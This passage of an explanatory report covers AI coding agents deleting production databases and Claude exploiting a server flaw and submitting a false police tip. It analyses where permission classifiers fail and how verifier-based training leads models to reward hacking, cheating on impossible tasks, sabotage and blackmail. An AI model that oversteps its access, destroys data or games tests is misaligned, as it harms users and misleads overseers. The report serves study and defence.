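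The agent made two serious mistakes. It replaced the state file without making sure Grigorev knew, and then chose a command that covered far more than the duplicates. Grigorev nevertheless wrote that the incident "was my fault", for delegating the plan, apply and destroy commands and for relying on backups without testing a full recovery. The database also had too little protection against deletion. AWS support staff found that the request was to delete everything, and AWS's systems carried it out.

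AWS staff found a snapshot that customers couldn't see and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Getting help quickly required a support plan that added about 10 per cent to the bill.

Grigorev then moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Agents no longer run Terraform commands there. Every night a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This checks whether a usable copy exists, which partly determines whether a deletion is safe.

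### PocketOS: a deletion nobody had asked for

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, described how an agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* summarises his account, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

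The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume contained the production data, and Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so both were deleted.

Nobody had asked the agent at PocketOS to delete anything. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a register of incidents, attributes the loss to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". That makes the incident sound like the one at DataTalks.Club, where the owner had asked for a deletion and the agent deleted too much.

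When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It said it had not checked whether other environments used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But an engineer could confirm these omissions from the record of the agent's commands, and its instructions did prohibit destructive actions without an explicit request.

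Other people's decisions made the mistake possible. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that PocketOS had created for managing internet domains. According to a Readwise copy of Crane's post, PocketOS didn't know that the token also had authority over everything else in its Railway account, and Railway gave no warning when it issued the token. Railway's interface also allowed volumes to be deleted without requiring confirmation.

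Crane blames Railway more than Cursor. The Daily WTF, a blog about software failures, agrees that such powerful tokens are a terrible idea but also faults PocketOS for storing one in its code. It quotes Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS's own latest usable backup was three months old, so the company depended on Railway to recover anything newer.

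Each of these parties could have prevented the loss without a better model. A token limited to domains would have blocked the deletion, and a backup kept elsewhere would have made it reversible. But neither safeguard would have corrected the agent's choice to delete something based on a guess, and with the narrower token the agent could still have deleted the wrong domain.

The outage lasted 30 hours. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the data after two days, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company then applied its existing 48-hour delay on deletions to more cases. The delay is useful because nobody has to know in advance which deletions are mistakes. The owner only has to notice a mistake within two days, which is likely for a production database but less likely for an archive that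 somebody opens once a year.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

The usual way to get the missing context is to ask the user. Coding agents can be set to confirm every action, to run without confirmation, or to do something in between. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* observes that practice is moving towards autonomy, which leaves the agent's own judgement as the only check between an instruction and an irreversible effect.

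Asking users for permission has not worked well. Anthropic's March post reports that Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

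Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a second AI model that judges each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused only six, so requiring human approval as well would have blocked very few more.

The testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a mistake would not have destroyed any of their own work. Developers may be more careful with their own databases. The study was also a test of attention, because the commands were clearly dangerous and a tester didn't need to know who owned a branch to refuse them.

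Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions with the classifier. However, users choose between the two modes, and those who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

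People seem to pay more attention when they are asked about fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans, against 3 per cent of its individual requests. Users must reject some plans over taste or cost rather than danger, but the rejections show that they read the plans.

### A classifier in place of the user

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the classifier by default, in what Anthropic calls auto mode. In October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

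The version of the classifier described in March receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to approve something it should block. It compares each action with a list of rules and then checks whether the user authorised the action. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces part of the default list, which blocks forced pushes, deletions of remote branches and direct pushes to a project's main branch. Anthropic makes an exception for pushes to the branch the agent is working on in that session. These rules approximate the difference between Ana's push and Ben's, using the only facts about ownership that the classifier is likely to have.

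The judgement has two stages. A quick first reading errs on the side of blocking, and anything it flags gets a second, slower reading. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and the two stages together only 0.4 per cent. But adding the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

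The 17 per cent miss rate represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The causes of the misses are more informative than the rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. In one case, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code) as permission for a forced push. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried had drawbacks that outweighed the benefits.

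So the classifier is better at judging what is visible in the command than what depends on somebody's intent. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on tasks that depend mostly on intent. They wrote 128 system administration requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the dangerous ones (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4 per cent).

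| Test | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Generated attempts to leak data (Anthropic, March) | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks added to real coding sessions (Anthropic, August) | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study with testers (Anthropic, August) | 11% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted (Anthropic, March) | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous administration tasks (Ji and colleagues, April) | 81.0% |

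Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their figure and Anthropic's 17 per cent to the different workload and do not see the two as contradictory, which seems right. Nobody knows what share of everyday requests is as ambiguous as those in their test, so neither figure is the miss rate a company should expect. Their test also dates from April, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since.

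Several of the changes give the classifier more context. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the current state of the repository. Before a push, it checks whether the destination is public, private or on a list of trusted places, because the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes. Both facts are recorded, so a program can look them up, but it can't look up whether an instruction to "clean up" included the branch that a colleague plans to return to next week.

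Anthropic's examples of actions blocked inside the company also involve a mismatch that is visible in the session. In one, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier had access to both the request and the role, so it could compare them.

A classifier's verdict is a judgement, like a reviewer's, and lacks the guarantee of a kernel's. Willison distrusts safeguards that may give different answers to the same question and prefers a sandbox that restricts access to files and network connections by fixed rules. A sandbox reliably limits what an agent can damage, but an agent that administers the production database needs access to it, and a fixed rule that lets the agent delete rows also lets it delete the wrong ones.

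In both posts, Anthropic recommends that people still review important changes to live systems themselves. An engineer who knows the system and reads one plan for one migration can bring facts that the classifier lacks. The testers caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but they were clicking through dozens of requests. In the March post, Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for users who already check every action carefully.

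### Claude on other people's websites

An agent working on the open web deals with systems whose owners never gave it instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports four kinds of unintended action by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted, accessed data restricted to people who had a token or had paid a fee, and exceeded the limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

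Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved homicide, and the model submitted an invented tip. On a practice page, submitting the form would have been what the task required. A program that checked whether the form had gone through would have recorded a success.

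In most of the cases, Claude could not finish a task as set and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, a pattern Anthropic calls persistence. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the company thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But Anthropic also points out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it combines training with classifiers and other defences. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the company said its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

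Anthropic found most of the cases by rereading transcripts, in a review that began in July 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report doesn't disclose how many incidents Anthropic found, how many transcripts it reread, or what fraction of runs included such actions. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate how often Claude does this or tell whether newer models do it less.

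Anthropic says its new monitoring tools blocked every case described in the report. It already knew about those cases, so this is weak evidence that the tools would block new ones. The company has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that the tools catch such behaviour reliably.

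## What does an AI learn when a program grades its work?

The agent that sped up the key-value store was searching for a solution to one task, and it found a program that passed every test but no longer stored its clients' data. In training, a program grades a model's attempts at many tasks and the grades change the model, so the model can learn to repeat a shortcut that passes. Whether it does depends on how the training procedure uses the grades and what kind of mistakes the grading program makes.

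### From a verdict to a change in the model

RLVR often uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a variant of it. One round works like this:

1. The model gets a problem and writes several attempts, for example eight programs for the same task. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. The outcome is the attempt's advantage.
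4. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

In symbols, attempt i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose two of the eight programs pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each fail has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58.

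A success counts for more when fewer programs pass. If only one of the eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes.

GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every word in it. If a program passes but contains a clumsy loop and a pointless comment, both become more likely along with the part that solved the problem. Habits unrelated to passing also appear in failed attempts, so the increases and decreases in their likelihood mostly cancel out over many attempts. But a habit that appears more often in passing attempts becomes more likely, whatever the reason for the correlation. In mathematics, a right answer reached through faulty reasoning earns the full reward if the verifier checks only the answer.

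### The verifier's law

The "verifier's law" that Wei proposed states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and it lists five conditions. Proofs, tested code and operations, meaning version control and system administration, meet them to different degrees:

| Condition | Proof | Tested code | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the formal statement is fixed | Mostly for results, less for code quality | Only if they know who owns what and what the owner wants |
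| Checking takes seconds | Usually | Often, though large test suites take longer | No, a mistake may surface weeks later |
| A computer can check many solutions at once | Yes | Yes | Only with a separate copy of the system for each attempt |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Yes, apart from bugs in the checker | Depends on the tests | No, a command can succeed and still be the wrong one |
| Solutions can be ranked from better to worse | No, only accepted or rejected | Partly, by tests passed or running time | Rarely |

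Wei thinks the last condition matters less than it seems, because a trainer can average pass-or-fail verdicts over many examples. Averaging doesn't help with a single hard theorem that a model never proves, because every attempt gets a zero, whether it was nearly right or nonsense.

A trainer can make operations easier to grade by building a practice server with invented owners and permissions. The trainer then knows whether the agent should delete a branch, so a program can grade the result. But the agent practises only with the facts the trainer thought to include. A less careful trainer might reward any command that returns an exit code of zero, which would give Ana's harmless push and Ben's destructive one the same score of 1.

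As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks are therefore a selected sample, and success on them is little evidence of how AI does on tasks that are hard to check. Nobody has measured the proportion the law refers to, so the law is better understood as a rule of thumb. It also describes how easily a model learns to pass the check, which is the same as learning the task only if the check's results match the quality of the work.

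### Why reward can reach 100 per cent while correctness stops at 80

Suppose that before training, 20 per cent of a model's attempts are correct, 5 per cent are wrong but accepted, and 75 per cent are rejected. Correct attempts and accepted mistakes get a reward of 1 and rejected attempts get 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In a simplified description of training, each group's share of attempts grows at a rate proportional to its reward minus the average. Correct attempts and accepted mistakes therefore grow at the same rate, and there are always four correct attempts for every accepted mistake.

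The table shows what happens as accepted attempts repeatedly double relative to rejected ones:

| Doublings | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 46% | 11% | 43% | 57% |
| 5 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 91% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Training has made the model right four times as often, but someone who watches only the reward will conclude that it is always right.

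Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe this kind of training as a filter. It moves probability from rejected answers to accepted ones without changing the mix among those it accepts. In practice, training usually takes gradient steps instead, which are small changes to the parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. These steps favour whichever accepted answer is already more likely. If two accepted answers to a problem have probabilities π₁ and π₂, and the model passes that problem with probability V, then the logarithm of π₁/π₂ grows at a rate proportional to

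(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V).

In the smallest possible case, a model gives a correct answer 20 per cent of the time, an accepted wrong answer 5 per cent of the time and a rejected answer 75 per cent of the time, with a separate parameter for each. Because the correct answer starts out more likely than the accepted wrong one, training widens the gap between them. By the time the reward reaches 99 per cent, the model is correct about 97 per cent of the time, well above the filter's 80 per cent.

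If the first two numbers are swapped, the correct answer starts at 5 per cent and the accepted mistake at 20. Correctness then rises to about 7 per cent before falling to about 2, while the reward still climbs to 99 per cent. The filter would have raised correctness from 5 to 20 per cent.

Reward hacking is gaining reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Moya and colleagues work out when training raises reward while lowering correctness. Let p be the share of attempts the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, so that correctness is p(1 − q). Correctness falls whenever p times the growth of q is larger than (1 − q) times the growth of p. In the swapped example, the model passes more often as it trains, and at first this adds more correct answers than the accepted mistake takes away. Later, passing more often adds few correct answers, and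 correctness falls.

### When many problems share one accepted mistake

A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a training step that makes an answer more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others. If the verifier accepts a certain mistake on most problems, the updates from those problems combine to make the mistake more likely. If it accepts the mistake on only one problem, the updates from the other problems make it less likely, because the mistake gets a below-average reward on them.

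Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. There were only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong number, so the rate of false acceptance was always the same. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong number.

Before training, 12.8 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5 per cent when each problem had its own wrong number, and the model ended up 97.4 per cent correct. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong number, the average rose to 16.0 per cent and the model ended up only 84.0 per cent correct. The ten runs with a shared wrong number ranged from 2 to 56 per cent, and five of them ended below the starting value. With steps three times as large, the shared mistake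 became more common in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

In a control experiment where each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared a mistake made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the shared parameters cause the effect.

This matters to anyone who has time to fix only some of a verifier's faults. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of false acceptances, and so would look equally good if judged by error count. One removed a mistake that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed mistakes that it accepted on one problem each. After training, the model was 98.7 per cent correct with the first repair and 90.9 per cent with the second. With the larger steps, the gap grew to 38 points.

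The model was very small, and the researchers had planted the mistakes in it beforehand. Nobody has yet measured how widely a large language model's accepted mistakes are shared, so the experiment supports a way of setting priorities but can't be used to predict figures for large models.

### Random errors mostly slow the learning

Some verifier errors follow no pattern that a model could learn. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Right answers still get more reward, averaging 0.8 against 0.1 for wrong ones, but the difference is 0.7 instead of the 1 it would be with a perfect verifier. This difference is called Youden's J, and it equals 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate.

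*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors change only how fast the model learns, as long as J is above zero. At zero the model learns nothing useful, and below zero it gets worse. In practice, training stops after a fixed amount of computing, so slower learning means a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that in coding experiments at J = 0.3, the final score fell from 20.8 to 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and to 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

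In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that a model could still learn well when some of its grades were wrong. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and, for randomly chosen groups of attempts, reversed every test result. With an accurate verifier, the model scored 0.890 on 90 other problems, where 1 would mean passing every test. Reversing up to 20 per cent of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30 per cent lowered it by about two. At 40 per cent the score dropped substantially.

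The advantage formula helps explain this. In the group with two passes, a reversal gives the two good programs −1.73 each and the six bad ones +0.58 each, which are the correct values with their signs flipped. If this happens to one group in five, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one, so it still has the right sign.

Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish a safe level of error. At a 20 per cent error rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Errors did more damage when they affected attempts separately. When each test result had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, the best score was 0.854, against 0.900 without errors, though they ran this version only twice. They drew new errors every time a problem came up, so a wrong program that passed once would not necessarily pass again.

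Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that do repeat. Their verifier compared answers with an incorrect answer key. Earlier researchers had reported that models learn almost as well from a key with only wrong answers as from a correct one. Zhu and Kang rechecked that key and found that about 16 per cent of its "wrong" answers were right. After they removed those answers, a model trained on the remaining key scored 8 to 10 points lower on mathematics tests than one trained on a correct key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answers in the right format.

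The study also covered real human errors, which appeared in 372 of a sample of 600 tasks that ask for a database query. Models trained on the original sample were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than those trained on a corrected version.

The two papers' findings are closer than they sound. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, training with an answer key that was 10 per cent wrong lowered scores by only about 1.5 points. The wrong answers also came from the model they trained, so the key rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make.

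Better scores don't always show that the model learned something from the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, which is a reason to be careful with the whole literature.

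### Errors that a model can learn to cause

A verifier's error is systematic when it depends on a feature of the model's attempt, such as a word or a format. If that feature makes the verifier accept wrong answers, the model can learn to produce it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, gave models sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built faults into the verifier that graded their answers. One faulty version accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any that contained "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, the model got 85.6 per cent of answers correct after training with an accurate verifier, 64.3 per cent with the "Certainly" fault, and 0.6 per cent with the "python" fault.

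The difference comes from what else the models wrote along with each word, because training had rewarded a whole way of answering. With "Certainly", the model started with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a computer program and made up its output, which produced wrong answers. In one example it answered −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

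Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how often the model already shows the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour accompanies right or wrong answers. When it accompanies wrong answers, frequent behaviour leads to collapse. If the behaviour is rare, it tends to disappear, because it has little chance of being rewarded before correct answers outweigh it.

The verifier's overall error rate therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will learn. In another version, the verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and the models stopped improving early. When the researchers limited the accepted errors to one direction, the verifier wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because all the remaining errors pushed their answers the same way.

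False rejections did less harm, even in an extreme case where the verifier rejected every answer in English. Learning was slow at first, but then the Qwen model switched to Chinese. The other model, OLMo, kept writing in English but added repeated words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. Neither change was intended, but both models then got better at arithmetic.

Faults like these can be easy to find. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty checkers and let simple search programs choose among ready-made answers, guided only by the reward. On mathematics problems, one search ended with an average reward of 0.967, although only 15.4 per cent of its answers satisfied a stricter checker. In 94 of 100 trials on such problems, two queries were enough to find a wrong answer that the faulty checker accepted. These searches didn't involve training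 a language model, so they don't show how quickly a real model would learn to use such faults.

A model can also learn the wrong skill from a verifier that works exactly as designed. Moya and colleagues mention tasks in which a model has to work out the general rule behind a set of labelled examples. The verifier checks only whether the response gives the right label for each example, so models trained this way often list the labels instead of working out the rule. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks.

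### Weak tests and false proofs

Most of these experiments used faults that researchers had built in. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a test suite in real use. Each programming task came with about three original tests, and another project had written about a hundred more. Zhang used the same 250 tasks to train one set of models with the original tests and another with the extra ones, and set the main analyses in advance.

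The original tests gave rewards 8.37 points higher than the extra tests would have. But on new tasks, the models trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 points better than those trained with the original tests, and the analysis makes a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About half were wrong, and the rest failed because of problems with the tests.

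The models didn't produce more of these wrong programs as training went on. They had made the same mistakes before training, and the weak tests kept accepting them. This is close to the filter, where training leaves the mix of accepted answers unchanged. Zhang trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, for 400 steps and does not claim the result holds for larger models or longer training.

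The wrong programs in this experiment looked like honest attempts with different bugs, so the AI had no single trick to learn. That may be why weak tests did much less harm here than the word "python" did in the arithmetic experiment.

Proof checkers give the most reliable verdicts, but the software around the kernel, the core program that checks each proof, can still fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes proofs in Lean, depended on a bug. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics, and two were for problems from the Putnam competition for university students.

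The bug was in a tactic called `apply?`, which searches for a theorem that would help with the current step. Lean itself had filled a gap in the proof with `sorry`, the marker for a missing step, and a second error suppressed the usual warning. The tactic then reported success although no finished theorem had gone through the ordinary kernel check. The program that counted successes treated the result as a proof the kernel had accepted, but the kernel had not accepted a false proof. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

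Ammanamanchi and colleagues take this as a sign that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, and the model may have found the bug by accident. But a bug like this would be especially harmful in training on theorems the model can't otherwise prove. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth passes because of the bug, the false proof gets the full +2.65, and there is no real proof to reinforce instead.

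Tests that reject correct code, like those OpenAI found in the SWE-bench benchmarks, can have the same effect. If no honest solution passes, any attempt that passes will have gotten around the test.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a company can't tell from its training records alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers, even if the records include every problem, attempt, verdict and parameter. The verifier could return the same verdicts whether all the answers it accepts are right or some are wrong. Training would then run the same way and leave the same records in both cases, so an alarm that uses only those records would go off equally often in both.

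No automatic correction based on the records is guaranteed to reduce accepted mistakes without also reducing correct answers, because the records don't show which accepted answers are wrong.

The proof assumes that the verifier is the only source of information about what is correct. A programmer who reads some accepted programs and sees that one just prints a fixed answer adds information the verifier didn't supply. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit, and use audits of some accepted responses to correct the training. In their language-model experiment, correctness had been falling while reward rose, and the correction made correctness rise again.

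Egashira and colleagues similarly replaced the faulty verifier with an accurate one in some training steps. When the fault had only stopped the model from improving, using the accurate verifier in every tenth step mostly solved the problem. They needed it in every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases the model kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty verifier, but it also learned to give right answers.

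Audits can also come before training. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The count predicted quite well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### How often models cheat on impossible tasks

Researchers can measure how often finished models cheat by giving them coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, for example because the tests contradict the instructions. Any pass is evidence of cheating, and a program can count the passes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on such tasks 45 per cent of the time by default. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29 per cent of samples.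 The two figures measure different things, so they don't show which model is more honest.

*Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5 per cent, falling to 20.0 per cent when it was told not to cheat. The older Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 45.0 to 37.5 per cent. Such instructions don't always help. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent with the instruction, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0 to 31.6 per cent.

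Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently. These rates show what a model tends to do when it can't succeed, so they don't describe everyday work, where most tasks have an honest solution. That behavior still matters because the person who set the task may not know it is impossible.

On ordinary benchmarks the effect is smaller but still noticeable. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran one benchmark under its standard conditions and then under stricter ones, and Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2 to 82.0 per cent. Cursor found such gaps far more common in newer models than in older ones, although OpenAI's GPT models didn't show the same increase. Cursor has an interest in such comparisons because it sells its own model, but it also reported that this model had the largest gap on another benchmark.

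### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn to misbehave elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an example from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to exploit the tests and then behaved badly in unrelated situations. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when a narrow fault spreads into broad misbehaviour like this.

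Inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tested. During training, developers tell the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat on the tests, but the bad behaviour doesn't spread beyond them. A plausible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to act against its developers' wishes in general only when they haven't permitted the cheating.

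Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The instructions hinted at ways to pass anyway. They then put the trained models in other situations. In one, a model could gain more influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it.

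Misbehaviour rose at about the same time as the models learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in models trained on a repaired version of the tasks. Models given the inoculation prompt cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that never cheated.

They also asked whether a developer could inoculate a model before training that the developer doesn't control. They trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploiting tests as a useful way to find faults. The models then spoke well of the practice and defended this view when challenged. But once they had learned to cheat, they misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. The documents caused some misbehaviour even before the models learned to cheat, mostly in the blackmail scenario,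 but the difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

In this experiment, cheating was the only way to earn a reward, which is rarely true of real training. The evidence for inoculation prompting is also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

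Fixing the tests is better where possible, because it stops the cheating as well as its spread. Inoculation prompting is useful against faults in the tests that nobody has found yet, but the model still exploits tests, and Jose and Stastny note that the prompting can make it learn to do so faster.

It is also unclear which false acceptances carry this risk. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were ordinary bugs that happened to pass, and Zhang points out that they don't involve the cheating that seems to drive the spread. If so, a weak test suite may mostly teach a model to be careless, while one it can deliberately get around may teach it something worse, though Zhang did not test this.

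## How can AI be trained and judged on work that no program can grade?

GRPO needs a score for each attempt, but the score doesn't have to come from a program. When no program can grade the work, developers can ask people which attempt they prefer or have another AI model grade each attempt against a list of criteria. They can also divide the work into parts that are easier to check, have models criticise each other's work, or wait to see how the work turns out. Each of these methods measures something slightly different from what people want, and a model in training can learn to exploit the difference.

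### Human preferences and reward models

People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write down a rule for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

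P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If a reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. The reward model can then score attempts during training without anyone reading them.

The scores are most reliable for answers like the ones people compared. As training changes the model, its answers look less like those, and some get scores they don't deserve. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that, beyond a certain point, raising a reward model's score lowers the score from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for what people want.

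A common precaution is to penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the quantity that training maximises as the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL,

where KL measures how far the model's answers to prompt x have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β leaves less room for exploiting the reward model, but also less room for improvement.

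The penalty doesn't help if the people who made the comparisons were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues describe writing as a fuzzy task on which people give reliable feedback, but they don't expect reliable feedback on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Most readers can tell whether a letter is clear, but they may prefer a wrong diagnosis if it sounds more confident than the right one.

### Rubrics and model judges

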